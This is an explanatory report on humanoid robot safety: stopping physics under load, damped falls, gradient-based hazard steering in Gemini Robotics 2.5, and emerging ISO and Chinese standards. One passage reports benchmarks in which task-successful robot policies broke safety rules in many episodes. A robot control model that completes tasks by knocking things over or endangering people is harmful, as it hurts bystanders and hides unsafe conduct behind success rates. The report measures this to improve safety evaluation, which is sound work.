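Carrying a load makes it harder for the robot to stop. To stop from 0.5 metres per second in half a second, it must decelerate at 1 m/s², which requires the point of support to be about 9 centimetres ahead of the combined centre of mass. A full load held out in front already moves that centre forward by almost 13 centimetres. The total is about 22 centimetres, slightly further than a human-sized foot reaches in front of the ankle. The robot therefore has to lean back, pull the load in, slow down more gently or take another step, none of which it can do if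 a stop command freezes every joint.

A robot that can't avoid falling can fall more gently if its motors damp the joints instead of letting them go limp. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes motor drives that do this when the robot loses its balance, and SONIC's emergency stop also damps the joints. Synapticon sells the drives and calls the result "safe guided falling". Its system supports up to 30 joints, enough for the 29 in a Unitree G1's body. The robot can still hit someone as it falls, so it needs clear floor around it.

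### Steering around hazards in version 2.5

A robot that stopped every time something was in its way would leave much of its work undone. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises safeguards that only block unsafe actions, because they abort the task. Many household dangers also come from harmless instructions. If a child reaches across a table that a robot has been told to clear, the robot has to avoid hurting the child and still finish clearing it.

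Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a method for this. It steers the robot's movements away from hazards while the model runs, so the robot can react to an obstacle that was not in its training data. A common way to steer a learned policy is to correct each planned movement with

a_new = a − η × ∇C(a)

where a is the planned movement and C is a penalty that grows as the movement gets closer to a hazard. ∇C(a) is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the size of the correction. Google DeepMind's own method may differ in detail.

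Suppose the planned path takes the robot's hand within 4 centimetres of a glass, and the safe distance is 10 centimetres. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall and η is 0.1, the first correction moves the path 1.2 centimetres further away. Each later correction removes a fifth of the remaining shortfall, so after 10 corrections the hand clears the glass by 9.4 centimetres. A real VLA may keep pulling the hand back towards the movement it learned, and the resulting path is then a compromise between doing the task and keeping a safe distance.

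The method can protect only against hazards that the system detects. It can also get stuck, for example if it has to steer away from a glass on the left and a person on the right at the same time. The robot should then stop or ask for help. Legs are harder to steer than hands, because a foot that is carrying the robot's weight cannot move until the other foot takes that weight.

Safe task completion reportedly improved by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, but neither figure is confirmed. If these are relative gains, the earlier model safely completed at most about 75% of tasks near obstacles and 70% near people.

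Safe completion is a much better measure than success alone. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, a simulated test in which tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. An ordinary success rate counts an attempt as successful even if the robot knocks something over while putting a pot on the burner. Version 2's success rates for picking things up may include such attempts.

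### A safety standard for robots that balance

The main international safety standards for robots were not written for humanoids in factories. A proposal for a new standard, which the British manufacturing trade association MTA circulated in April 2025, describes the gap. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

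ISO 25785-1, a proposed standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), would cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This definition fits a walking Apollo 2 but not a version mounted on a fixed base. By June 2026 the document had reached the committee draft stage, and ISO had opened a consultation on it.

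Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot parts and belongs to the working group. Members have been trying to define safety outcomes and leave the technical method to manufacturers. For example, a rule might require that a robot not injure a bystander when it loses power, without specifying whether it should kneel, damp its joints or stay behind a fence.

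The draft covers the significant hazards of normal use and of misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO's public summary describes this scope but gives no numerical limits, such as a maximum stopping distance or a permitted force in a fall. Part 2 will cover how companies integrate such robots into a workplace, which is likely to matter a great deal because the safe distance depends on the robot's speed, its load and where people walk.

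ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to a humanoid tidying a living room. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, as they may be when a team records training examples by teleoperation. Robots in homes come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, and ISO had a revised version in final draft in June 2026. The revision considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. DIN, Germany's national standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a German and European standard.

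Research has the same imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with much less work on cybersecurity, standards or social effects. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft plan from August that includes capability tests, common interfaces and safety. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported that China's industry ministry would seek comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety. The proposed standard on ethical design would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and to get a user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. These standards have not yet taken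 effect, and the comment period runs from 3 to 9 December.
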